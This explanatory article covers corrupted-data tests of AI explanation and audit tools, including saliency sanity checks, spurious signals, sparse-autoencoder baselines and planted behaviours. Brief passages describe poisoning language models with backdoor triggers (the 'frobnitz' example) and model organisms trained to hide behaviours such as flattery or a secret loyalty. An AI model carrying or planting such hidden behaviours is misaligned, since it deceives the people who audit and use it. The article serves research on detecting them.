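# Testing whether analysis tools respond to deliberately corrupted training data

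## What is a corrupted-data test?

A corrupted-data test checks whether a tool for explaining or auditing AI models works. Researchers alter training data in a precisely known way, train a model on it, and see whether the tool's output reflects the alteration. This gives them at least one known fact about the model to check the tool against. They seldom have one otherwise, because nobody can look up why a neural network gave the output it gave, and the tools often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the parts of the input identically.

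In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort X-rays of children's hands by age group, after pasting a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto the X-rays of the pre-puberty class. The tag has nothing to do with age, but in this data set it identifies the class, so a network can classify those X-rays correctly from the tag alone. The researchers ran several explanation tools on the network to see whether the tag would show up in the explanations. For the most part, it showed up when they used tagged images but not when they simulated a user who didn't know about the tag.

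### How training lets a corruption in

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the simplest kind of training, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. An X-ray might be labeled "pre-puberty", for example. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. To lower the loss, a training program repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient as it works through the data.

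A language model trains in the same way, except that its labels come from the text itself, since the right answer at each point is the next word. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific data set, and it is the usual way to plant a behaviour in a language model.

Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, whether it relies on the bones or the tag. A large network can even memorise its examples one by one, so researchers measure accuracy on test examples that they kept out of training.

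### The recipe

1. Choose a corruption, and write down what a working tool should output in response.
2. Train two models with the same design and settings: a clean model on the original data and a corrupted model on the altered data.
3. Carry out a manipulation check: confirm, without using the tool under test, that the corruption really changed the model.
4. Run the tool on both models, with the same inputs.
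5. Compare the two outputs with each other and, where the corruption fixes a right answer, with that answer.
6. Add controls that show how good a score could arise with no real detection at all.

Some researchers remove data instead of altering it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a given property, such as a particular grammatical construction, from one copy of a text collection. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, starting both from the same random weights. This is a sensible precaution, since findings cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) show that a different random start alone can radically change an explanation.

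The first thing to look for in one of these studies is the manipulation check, which tests whether the corruption affected the model. If it didn't, a tool that finds nothing is correct, but the test will count it as a failure. In the hospital-tag study, Adebayo and colleagues checked this with a "spurious score". They took untagged X-rays that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction switched to pre-puberty. They considered a network corrupted only if its score was above 0.85, and clean only if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal in the study.

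### Ways to corrupt the data

The crudest corruption is label shuffling, in which researchers randomly permute all the training labels, so that inputs no longer predict labels and the network can only memorise. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this as a test of explanations. They trained networks to get more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. On new images the same networks did no better than guessing, which confirms that the corruption had worked.

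Label flipping gives wrong labels to a chosen fraction of the examples. It imitates a common fault, since labels often come from rules of thumb or non-expert crowd workers, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Attackers can also flip labels, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes as a simple way to poison a model. The damage may be hard to notice. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a birds-versus-dogs data set, and the network still got 88% of test images right, compared with 94% for a normal one.

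A spurious signal, such as the hospital tag, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues used the background as the signal, putting every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned this signal, they showed it backgrounds with no animal in them, which it sorted with 97% accuracy.

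Poisoned examples are training examples that someone inserts or alters to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary evaluations can therefore miss it, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), the trigger was the nonsense word "frobnitz" and the behaviour was to answer "QZXBT". The paper used leave-out retraining as a check, which means removing chosen training examples, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour weakens. Removing the responsible examples lowered the behaviour score by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing an equal number of random other examples changed nothing.

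A planted behaviour is one that researchers deliberately train into a language model so that an audit has something known to find. They call the resulting model a model organism, a term from biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models covering 14 behaviours, from flattery to a secret geopolitical loyalty. They confirmed that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the model before fine-tuning, which is a fairly low bar. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 smaller versions, built on a different base model, with a stricter test, which required the behaviour to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than in the base model. Seven passed. If an auditing tool had found nothing in the other six,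 that would have been weak evidence against the tool.

### The tools under test

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change in it would change the prediction a lot. A saliency map displays these scores as an image. Concept methods estimate how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag", rather than on individual pixels. They cannot detect a concept that nobody has defined.

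Training-data attribution scores the training examples instead, by how much each contributed to a given behaviour. Ideally one would delete an example, retrain, and see what changed, but that takes a full training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result from gradients. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues give, the influence of a training example z on a query q is

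I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Without H, the score is positive when the two gradients point the same way. A training step that lowers the loss on z then lowers it on q as well, so a positive score predicts that the model would have done worse on q without z. H corrects this estimate for curvature. For a large language model, H is far too big to invert, so practical methods approximate it, and those that need the least compute leave it out.

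In an alignment audit, auditors use tools to look for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. A black-box tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue. A white-box tool also reads or changes the model's internals. Model diffing compares the internals or outputs of a fine-tuned model with those of the original model.

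Not every corruption suits every tool.

| Corruption | Tools it mainly tests | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | Feature attribution | Explanations of the same inputs differ substantially between the clean and the corrupted model |
| Label flipping | Training-data attribution; sometimes feature attribution | The wrongly labelled examples rank near the top |
| Spurious signal | Feature attribution, concept methods, training-data attribution | The signal scores high in the corrupted model and low in the clean one |
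| Poisoned examples | Training-data attribution | The poisoned examples rank near the top for the unwanted behaviour |
| Planted behaviour | Black-box and white-box auditing tools | An auditor identifies the behaviour more often with the tool than without it |

### What a changed output proves

If someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the model, and gets the same explanations as before, those explanations never held any information about how scans relate to diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues made this argument for shuffled labels, and it holds generally. A tool whose output stays the same after a change cannot explain anything that depends on what was changed. Their cautionary example is an edge detector, an image filter that marks outlines. It uses neither the model nor the training data, yet its pictures look strikingly like some saliency maps. A failed test rules a tool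 out only for tasks that depend on what the researchers altered.

Passing a corrupted-data test is much weaker evidence about a tool than failing one. Imagine a tool that feeds the model's weights into a random number generator and prints the resulting noise. Its output explains nothing, but any change to the training data changes the weights and so changes the output completely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the shuffled-label test as a measure on which low similarity between the two models' explanations is good, so this tool would get a nearly perfect score. A useful tool's output must change when the data is corrupted, but that change is far from enough to show that a tool is useful. Serious tools can also pass for bad reasons. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example may get a high influence score because it shares with the query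 some other feature that tends to occur alongside the property under study.

Controls catch some of this. Researchers can run a negative control, which is a method with no information about the target behaviour, to see how well it scores anyway. They can also run the real tool on a system where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper collects reports of AI tools that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends comparing any finding with what the same tool returns for such a network.

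### Three levels of demand

A corrupted-data test can set weaker or stricter requirements for a tool's output. The weakest is that the output changes, so that the saliency map for a given hand differs between the clean and the corrupted network. A stricter requirement is that the output points to the corruption, with the highest scores falling on the tag. The strictest is that a user who does not know about the tag can work out from the output that the network relies on it.

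Such a user may not think to try a tagged image, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' explanations on untagged X-rays. Users may also miss information that an output contains. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations hold a significant amount of information about spurious signals nobody has named in advance, although earlier work suggested that people struggle to find them. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem when the auditor was an AI agent, which failed to use the right evidence even when some tools surfaced it. Auditing games address this by scoring the whole process. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes them as scoring a tool by how much it helps an auditor who is trying to uncover a hidden behaviour.

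When a tool is used to decide whether a model is corrupted, both its sensitivity and its false alarm rate matter. Sensitivity is the share of corrupted models that the tool flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A tool that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but can't tell corrupted models from clean ones. The same trade-off applies to flagging individual training examples. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), one threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped labels while flagging only 0.40% of the correct ones, but a slightly lower threshold flagged far more of the correct ones.

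In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) show that a high hit rate can accompany many false or minor reports. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke, 24 of which had one planted flaw each. They planted the flaws in the models' outputs rather than the training data, but hits and false alarms are counted the same way. The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those failures were real but small irregularities, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

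Three quarters of the models in that study had a planted flaw. When flaws are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the models a tool flags. If one model in a hundred were flawed, a tool with 96% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate would be wrong about roughly ten of every eleven models it flagged.

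## Do explanations change when the training labels are shuffled?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled training labels to test explanations, and much later work either repeats or disputes their experiment. They used two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). After shuffling, a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. On each set they trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and a simpler network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel. With the true digit labels, the convolutional network classifies 99.2% of new images correctly and the simpler one 98.7%. With shuffled labels, both networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

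Only the clean network has learned what a 7 looks like, so a working method should produce a low correlation between the two networks' saliency maps for the same image. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map from lowest score to highest and then correlates the rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The researchers computed it once on the raw scores and once on the absolute values, which discard the sign.

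### The methods and their results

Let S(x) be the score that the network gives to one class for the image x. The five main methods all use the gradient of this score.

- The gradient method uses ∂S/∂x itself as the map.
- Gradient times input, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x̄, which is usually all black. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.
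- Guided Backpropagation changes one step in computing the gradient. Many image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the calculation runs backwards through these units, the method sets negative gradients to zero as well, which makes the picture cleaner.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a coarse grid of responses, Aᵏ. The average gradient of S over that grid gives a weight αₖ, and the map is the positive part of Σ αₖAᵏ.

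There are also two variants. SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over several noisy copies of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

The gradient passed, with or without SmoothGrad, because its maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. GradCAM also passed, and its maps broke into disconnected patches. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible, so whether these methods passed depended on how one compared the maps. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for explanations of a properly trained network.

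"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail overall, but the evidence against Guided Backpropagation is weaker on shuffled labels alone. Its maps changed visibly, and the criticism was that they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and so still looked plausible. The clear failure comes from the paper's other test, which randomizes the network's weights.

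### Why the sign matters

A four-pixel example shows how the choice of metric can reverse the result. Two linear models score the image x = (1, 1, 0, 0) by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The clean model has weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and gives the image a score of 1. The corrupted model has weights (−2, 1, 1, −3) and gives it a score of −1. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

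| Method | Clean model | Corrupted model | Rank correlation with signs | Rank correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, 3, 1) | (−2, 1, 1, −3) | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The gradient passes either way. The gradient-times-input maps are exact opposites if one keeps the signs and identical if one drops them. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same maps as gradient times input here. (The 2018 paper's derivation for linear models has a stray factor of one half, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

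Most of the misleading agreement comes from the black pixels, where multiplying the gradient by an input of zero gives zero whatever the network has learned. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black ones tie for last place in both maps, and the white ones fill the top places. If a share p of the pixels is white, a share q is black, and the two networks' gradients are unrelated, the white pixels are in unrelated orders and the expected rank correlation is 3q/(3q + p²). With one white pixel in five, this is 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though the networks are unrelated. If the values keep their signs when ranked, the expected correlation is 0.

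Adebayo and colleagues showed much the same thing by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients. The image dominated the product, especially for mostly black images. One of the paper's conference reviewers thought the real problem was that these methods treat the value zero as special. Special treatment makes some sense for MNIST, where black means no pen stroke, but in a photograph black is just another colour.

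*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who showed that the method passes the weight test when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. So it would be wrong to conclude that Integrated Gradients ignores what the network has learned. The signs separate the pixels that raise the score from those that lower it, but people often look at maps of absolute values, which can hide the part of the method's output that changed.

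### Randomising the weights instead of the data

The companion test needs no retraining. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and checked whether the explanations changed. In one version they randomised one layer after another, from the output down towards the input. In the other they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone. They used the small networks and also Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages.

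The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network was randomised. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change, however much of the network was random. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

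In the most worrying example, the researchers ran Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, and again on the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor relying on such a map would see almost the same picture even if the network had learned nothing about bones.

A random network can produce a sensible-looking map partly because of its convolutional design. The paper works through a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at those neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. Inside a uniform region, the same units are on around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it, so edges show up in the map even though the filter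 is random. The reviewer quoted above replied that a network like this is a crude edge detector, in which case a map full of edges may be a correct explanation of it.

The weight test takes less compute than the shuffled-label test but is easier to pass. It compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing or has lost part of what it learned. In the shuffled-label test, both networks are trained and may have learned similar low-level filters, so a method has to respond to what the network learned from the labels.

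### When there is only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that MNIST confounds the weight test because each image contains only a digit. A random network that roughly preserves its input will produce a map of the digit, which is also the right explanation of a trained network. The two maps will therefore look alike even if the method works perfectly. Photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception v3, have a milder form of the problem, since most show a single centred object.

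Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map would highlight only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object as well as the plain gradient did, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random network.

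This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But on the hand X-ray task, the method produced the same maps for two very different networks. A user would have to know in advance which kind of task they were dealing with.

Yona and Greenfeld say that their criticism concerns the weight test, but the reasoning also applies to shuffled labels. A network that has to memorise which digit got which random label can only use the digit itself. The conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper similarly said that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. After raising the paper's rating, the reviewer still wanted a thorough discussion of the shuffled-label test.

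The objection applies when maps are only partly similar, because two maps that agree on which region matters may both be right. It doesn't defend a method that gives exactly the same output for two networks that compute different things. The Guided Backpropagation maps did change when the labels were shuffled, so the objection applies to them, and the 2018 result is weaker evidence about that method than its reputation suggests.

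Yona and Greenfeld's digit-and-shape experiment also suggests a better test. Both networks trained on the same pictures with different labels, as in a corrupted-data test, but the researchers knew which part of the picture each map should highlight. Researchers also know this when they plant spurious signals themselves.

### Low similarity rewards noise

Pure noise can pass both randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues prove this for comparisons that use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure that researchers often use to compare saliency maps. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

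(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are statistically unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to almost nothing. Binder and colleagues extend the argument to several other measures. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since it also goes to zero for unrelated maps.

In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise. A plain gradient map may therefore score well partly because it is noisy. Neither the shuffled-label test nor the weight test can distinguish this effect from real sensitivity to the model, which casts doubt on the methods that passed.

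Binder and colleagues' other objection applies only to the weight test. When researchers randomise a network from the top down, the lower layers stay as they were. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a correct explanation will leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random unit, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is about 3% at most. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the output. In all these cases a faithful explanation should stay partly the same, and it would get a lower score on the test as a result.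 Training on shuffled labels avoids this problem because it sets every layer anew, leaving no part of the clean network in place.

Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with an occlusion test to show that the problem matters in practice. They replaced the regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking is roughly the reverse of the weight test's.

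Occlusion scores, which alter pixels and measure the effect on the network's output, have problems too. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether such scores rank explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next, using one network trained on small colour images. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. When they removed the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant, an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all scored among the best.

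Tomsett and colleagues did not study SSIM or rank correlation between two networks' maps, so their findings do not count against either randomisation test. If anything, the findings weaken the case against the tests, because Binder and colleagues rely on an occlusion score. However, Binder and colleagues blurred whole regions, while Tomsett and colleagues altered single pixels.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They advise using the weight test as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank the methods that pass. Their advice seems right for the shuffled-label test too. A 2026 checklist by Sarpong and Commey still includes both tests.

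### A second clean network

The shuffled-label test compares two separate training runs. A different random start can change an explanation by itself, so a change after shuffling may have little to do with the labels. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), for instance, explanation methods ranked the words differently for text classifiers that were functionally equivalent but started from different random weights.

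The obvious control is to train a second clean network from a new random start and measure how much its maps differ from the first one's. Shuffling the labels has an effect only to the extent that the corrupted network's maps differ from the first network's by more than this. Adebayo and colleagues instead calibrated their metrics by comparing real maps with random noise, and got values very close to zero. This gives a baseline for unrelated maps, but doesn't measure how similar the maps of two clean networks would be.

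Later repeats of the experiment leave the same question open. *Time to Focus* (2022) permuted the labels of time-series data, found that rank correlations were low overall, and concluded that the explanations depend heavily on the labels. It is hard to say how heavily without knowing the correlation between two networks trained on unshuffled labels.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They trained one on images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box positions until it scored 80% on its training images by the usual measure for detectors. None of the methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation. However, they judged the saliency maps by eye, and for some objects only the map's texture and intensity had changed. Because they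 corrupted both the labels and the boxes, one can't tell which changed the maps.

Their weight tests give another reason not to judge a method apart from the detector it is used on. Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units. One of their detectors, EfficientDet-D0, has none, so the two methods are the same there. On an older detector, Faster R-CNN, the Guided Backpropagation maps kept a checkerboard pattern even when the weights were random.

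### Shuffled labels and language models

The review *Unifying VXAI* finds that researchers have reported the shuffled-label test only for feature attribution, and that some shuffled only part of the labels. It adds that the test would work for any kind of explanation, as long as one can measure how similar two explanations are.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) used BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and compared its explanations with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. It also ran the weight test, which, according to Binder and colleagues, showed that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change.

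Recent studies of language models mostly shuffle labels for purposes other than testing explanations. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025), the labels described which of three relations held between two concepts. When the author permuted the labels before training, accuracy stayed near one third. A plot of BERT's internal representations showed separate clusters for the three relations after normal training, but no separate clusters after training on the permuted labels. The experiment therefore also tested a very simple analysis tool, the cluster plot, which responded to the corrupted data as it should.

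Other researchers shuffle the labels used to train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a language model's internal activations contain some piece of information. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained three-way probes on 13 language models. The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time with real labels and averaged 33%, which is chance, with shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran the same control on five models, and accuracy again stayed near chance.

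These two studies shuffle the labels used to train the probe and leave the language model unchanged. The control therefore shows that the probe needs real labels to score well, but not whether the probe's results would change if the model had learned something different. None of the three recent studies repeats the 2018 experiment by running feature attribution on a language model trained with shuffled labels.

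### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

For language models, the idea behind the weight test has had more influence than shuffled labels, mainly through work on sparse autoencoders. At each word, or piece of a word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and single numbers in it seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite this list x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

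x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and zⱼ is how strongly it is active. Training lowers the error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the reconstruction, and keeps almost all of the zⱼ at zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, will then stand for one recognisable concept. They usually check this with an interpretability score. A language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it, and a model then tries to predict from the description where the latent is active.

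*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Neither overlapped with the scores of a control that replaced every word with fresh noise each time it occurred, which were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

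The likely reason is similar to the problem with MNIST, with the words of the text in place of the digit. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is active whenever "trainers" appears. The description "mentions trainers" then predicts the latent's activity very well. The score is correct about the latent but doesn't measure what the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish random models from trained ones by measuring how widely a latent's activity spreads over different words. In random models the activity stayed concentrated on one or a few words, while in trained models it spread further in later layers, and some latents had descriptions that held across many words.

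In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed the dictionary directions at random values in one baseline, and the encoder, which determines when each latent becomes active, in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a given concept with individual latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact in the model while leaving others intact.

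Those comparisons make the random baselines look somewhat better than they are, because soft-frozen directions can still learn. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also reach 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to that starting point. The fully frozen versions did worse on some measures. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the model's activations and the soft-frozen version explained 79%, but the two frozen versions explained only 58% and 60%. The frozen versions scored roughly 0.6 on editing. The result for picking out concepts holds up better, since in one setting a completely random dictionary matched the trained one at 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance.

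Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all from the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

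Heap and colleagues randomise the network under study, and Korznikov and colleagues randomise the tool. Their results show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the tool has found something the model learned, which matters when auditors use sparse autoencoders to look for planted behaviours. Because neither study corrupts the training data, they don't show whether an autoencoder's output would change in the right way if the language model had trained on different data.

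*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) comes closer, because it compares models before and after further training and uses both controls that the 2018 experiment lacked. It used a sparse autoencoder to measure how far fine-tuning on example answers shifts a model's internals, and compared this shift with the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The shift was 15.9 standard deviations outside that variation, and 16.4 when random directions replaced the trained autoencoder. Reinforcement learning produced no detectable shift with either method. The measurement therefore did detect fine-tuning, but the autoencoder's learned features added nothing to it, at least compared with the single random dictionary tested.

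## Do explanations reveal a planted spurious signal?

A planted spurious signal allows a stricter test than shuffled labels, because researchers know which part of the input a correct explanation should highlight.

### Birds against the sky

In the 2020 birds-and-dogs experiment, Adebayo and colleagues ran 15 attribution methods on 190 images with the planted sky and bamboo backgrounds. They used SSIM to compare the resulting attribution maps with two masks that represented the correct explanation. The first mask gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies the first by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

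On the first mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two were squared SmoothGrad, which squares each SmoothGrad score, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image. They scored 0.063 and 0.075. On the second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and these two scored highest. The paper treats both sets of scores as evidence that the maps identify the background.

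The second mask is a weak standard because it comes partly from the method's own output. If a method highlights the wrong part of an empty background, the mask contains the same mistake, so the highlight counts as correct.

The reversal probably also reflects a quirk of SSIM. Squaring shrinks small values relative to large ones, which tends to leave a nearly black map with a few bright points. For two nearly black patches, the small constants in the SSIM formula dominate and the score approaches 1, whatever the patches contain. Such maps would score high against each other and low against a uniformly bright background. This could also explain why, for the same pictures of clothing, VarGrad maps from the paper's clothing classifier and digit classifier had an SSIM of 0.92.

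Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the first mask may be wrong too. They found that a network trained on these pictures can also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. The original network's 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that it can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal, so a map that highlights both could be correct. They add that cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background contains information about the animal.

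### Wrong labels barely change the maps

The same paper's label-flipping experiment, with 10% of the training labels wrong, had a very different result. For a given training image, Adebayo and colleagues compared the map from a network trained on it with the right label to the map from a network trained on it with the wrong label. The two maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would be little help in finding wrongly labelled images.

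This failure is less serious than it looks. A planted background changes where the useful evidence is, but a wrong label changes only which answer the evidence should support. With two classes, a pixel that counts towards "bird" counts against "dog", so a map that discards the sign can be the same under either label.

The network may also not have learned all the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was about 93%. If that was measured against the altered labels, the network could have reached it by learning every correct label and only about a third of the wrong ones. An unchanged map is correct for any image whose wrong label the network didn't learn.

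### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study has clean networks for comparison and signals that mark only one class. Besides the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues used a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They planted these in hand X-rays, in knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and in photographs of ten dog breeds. After using the spurious score to confirm which networks were corrupted and which were clean, they computed three measures for feature attribution, all based on SSIM:

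- **Known signal:** the similarity between the corrupted network's map of an image with the signal and an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the similarity between the corrupted and the clean network's maps of an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because a user who never sees the signal would then have little chance of noticing a problem.
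- **False alarm:** the similarity between the clean and the corrupted network's maps of an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the method would then cast suspicion on a network that ignores the signal. A variant compares the clean network's map with the ideal map.

The scores for the tag, in the order hands, knees and dogs, were as follows.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal map |
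|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

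The paper concludes that the methods can find a visible signal the user already knows about. Guided Backpropagation, which did badly when researchers randomised the weights, had the best known-signal scores.

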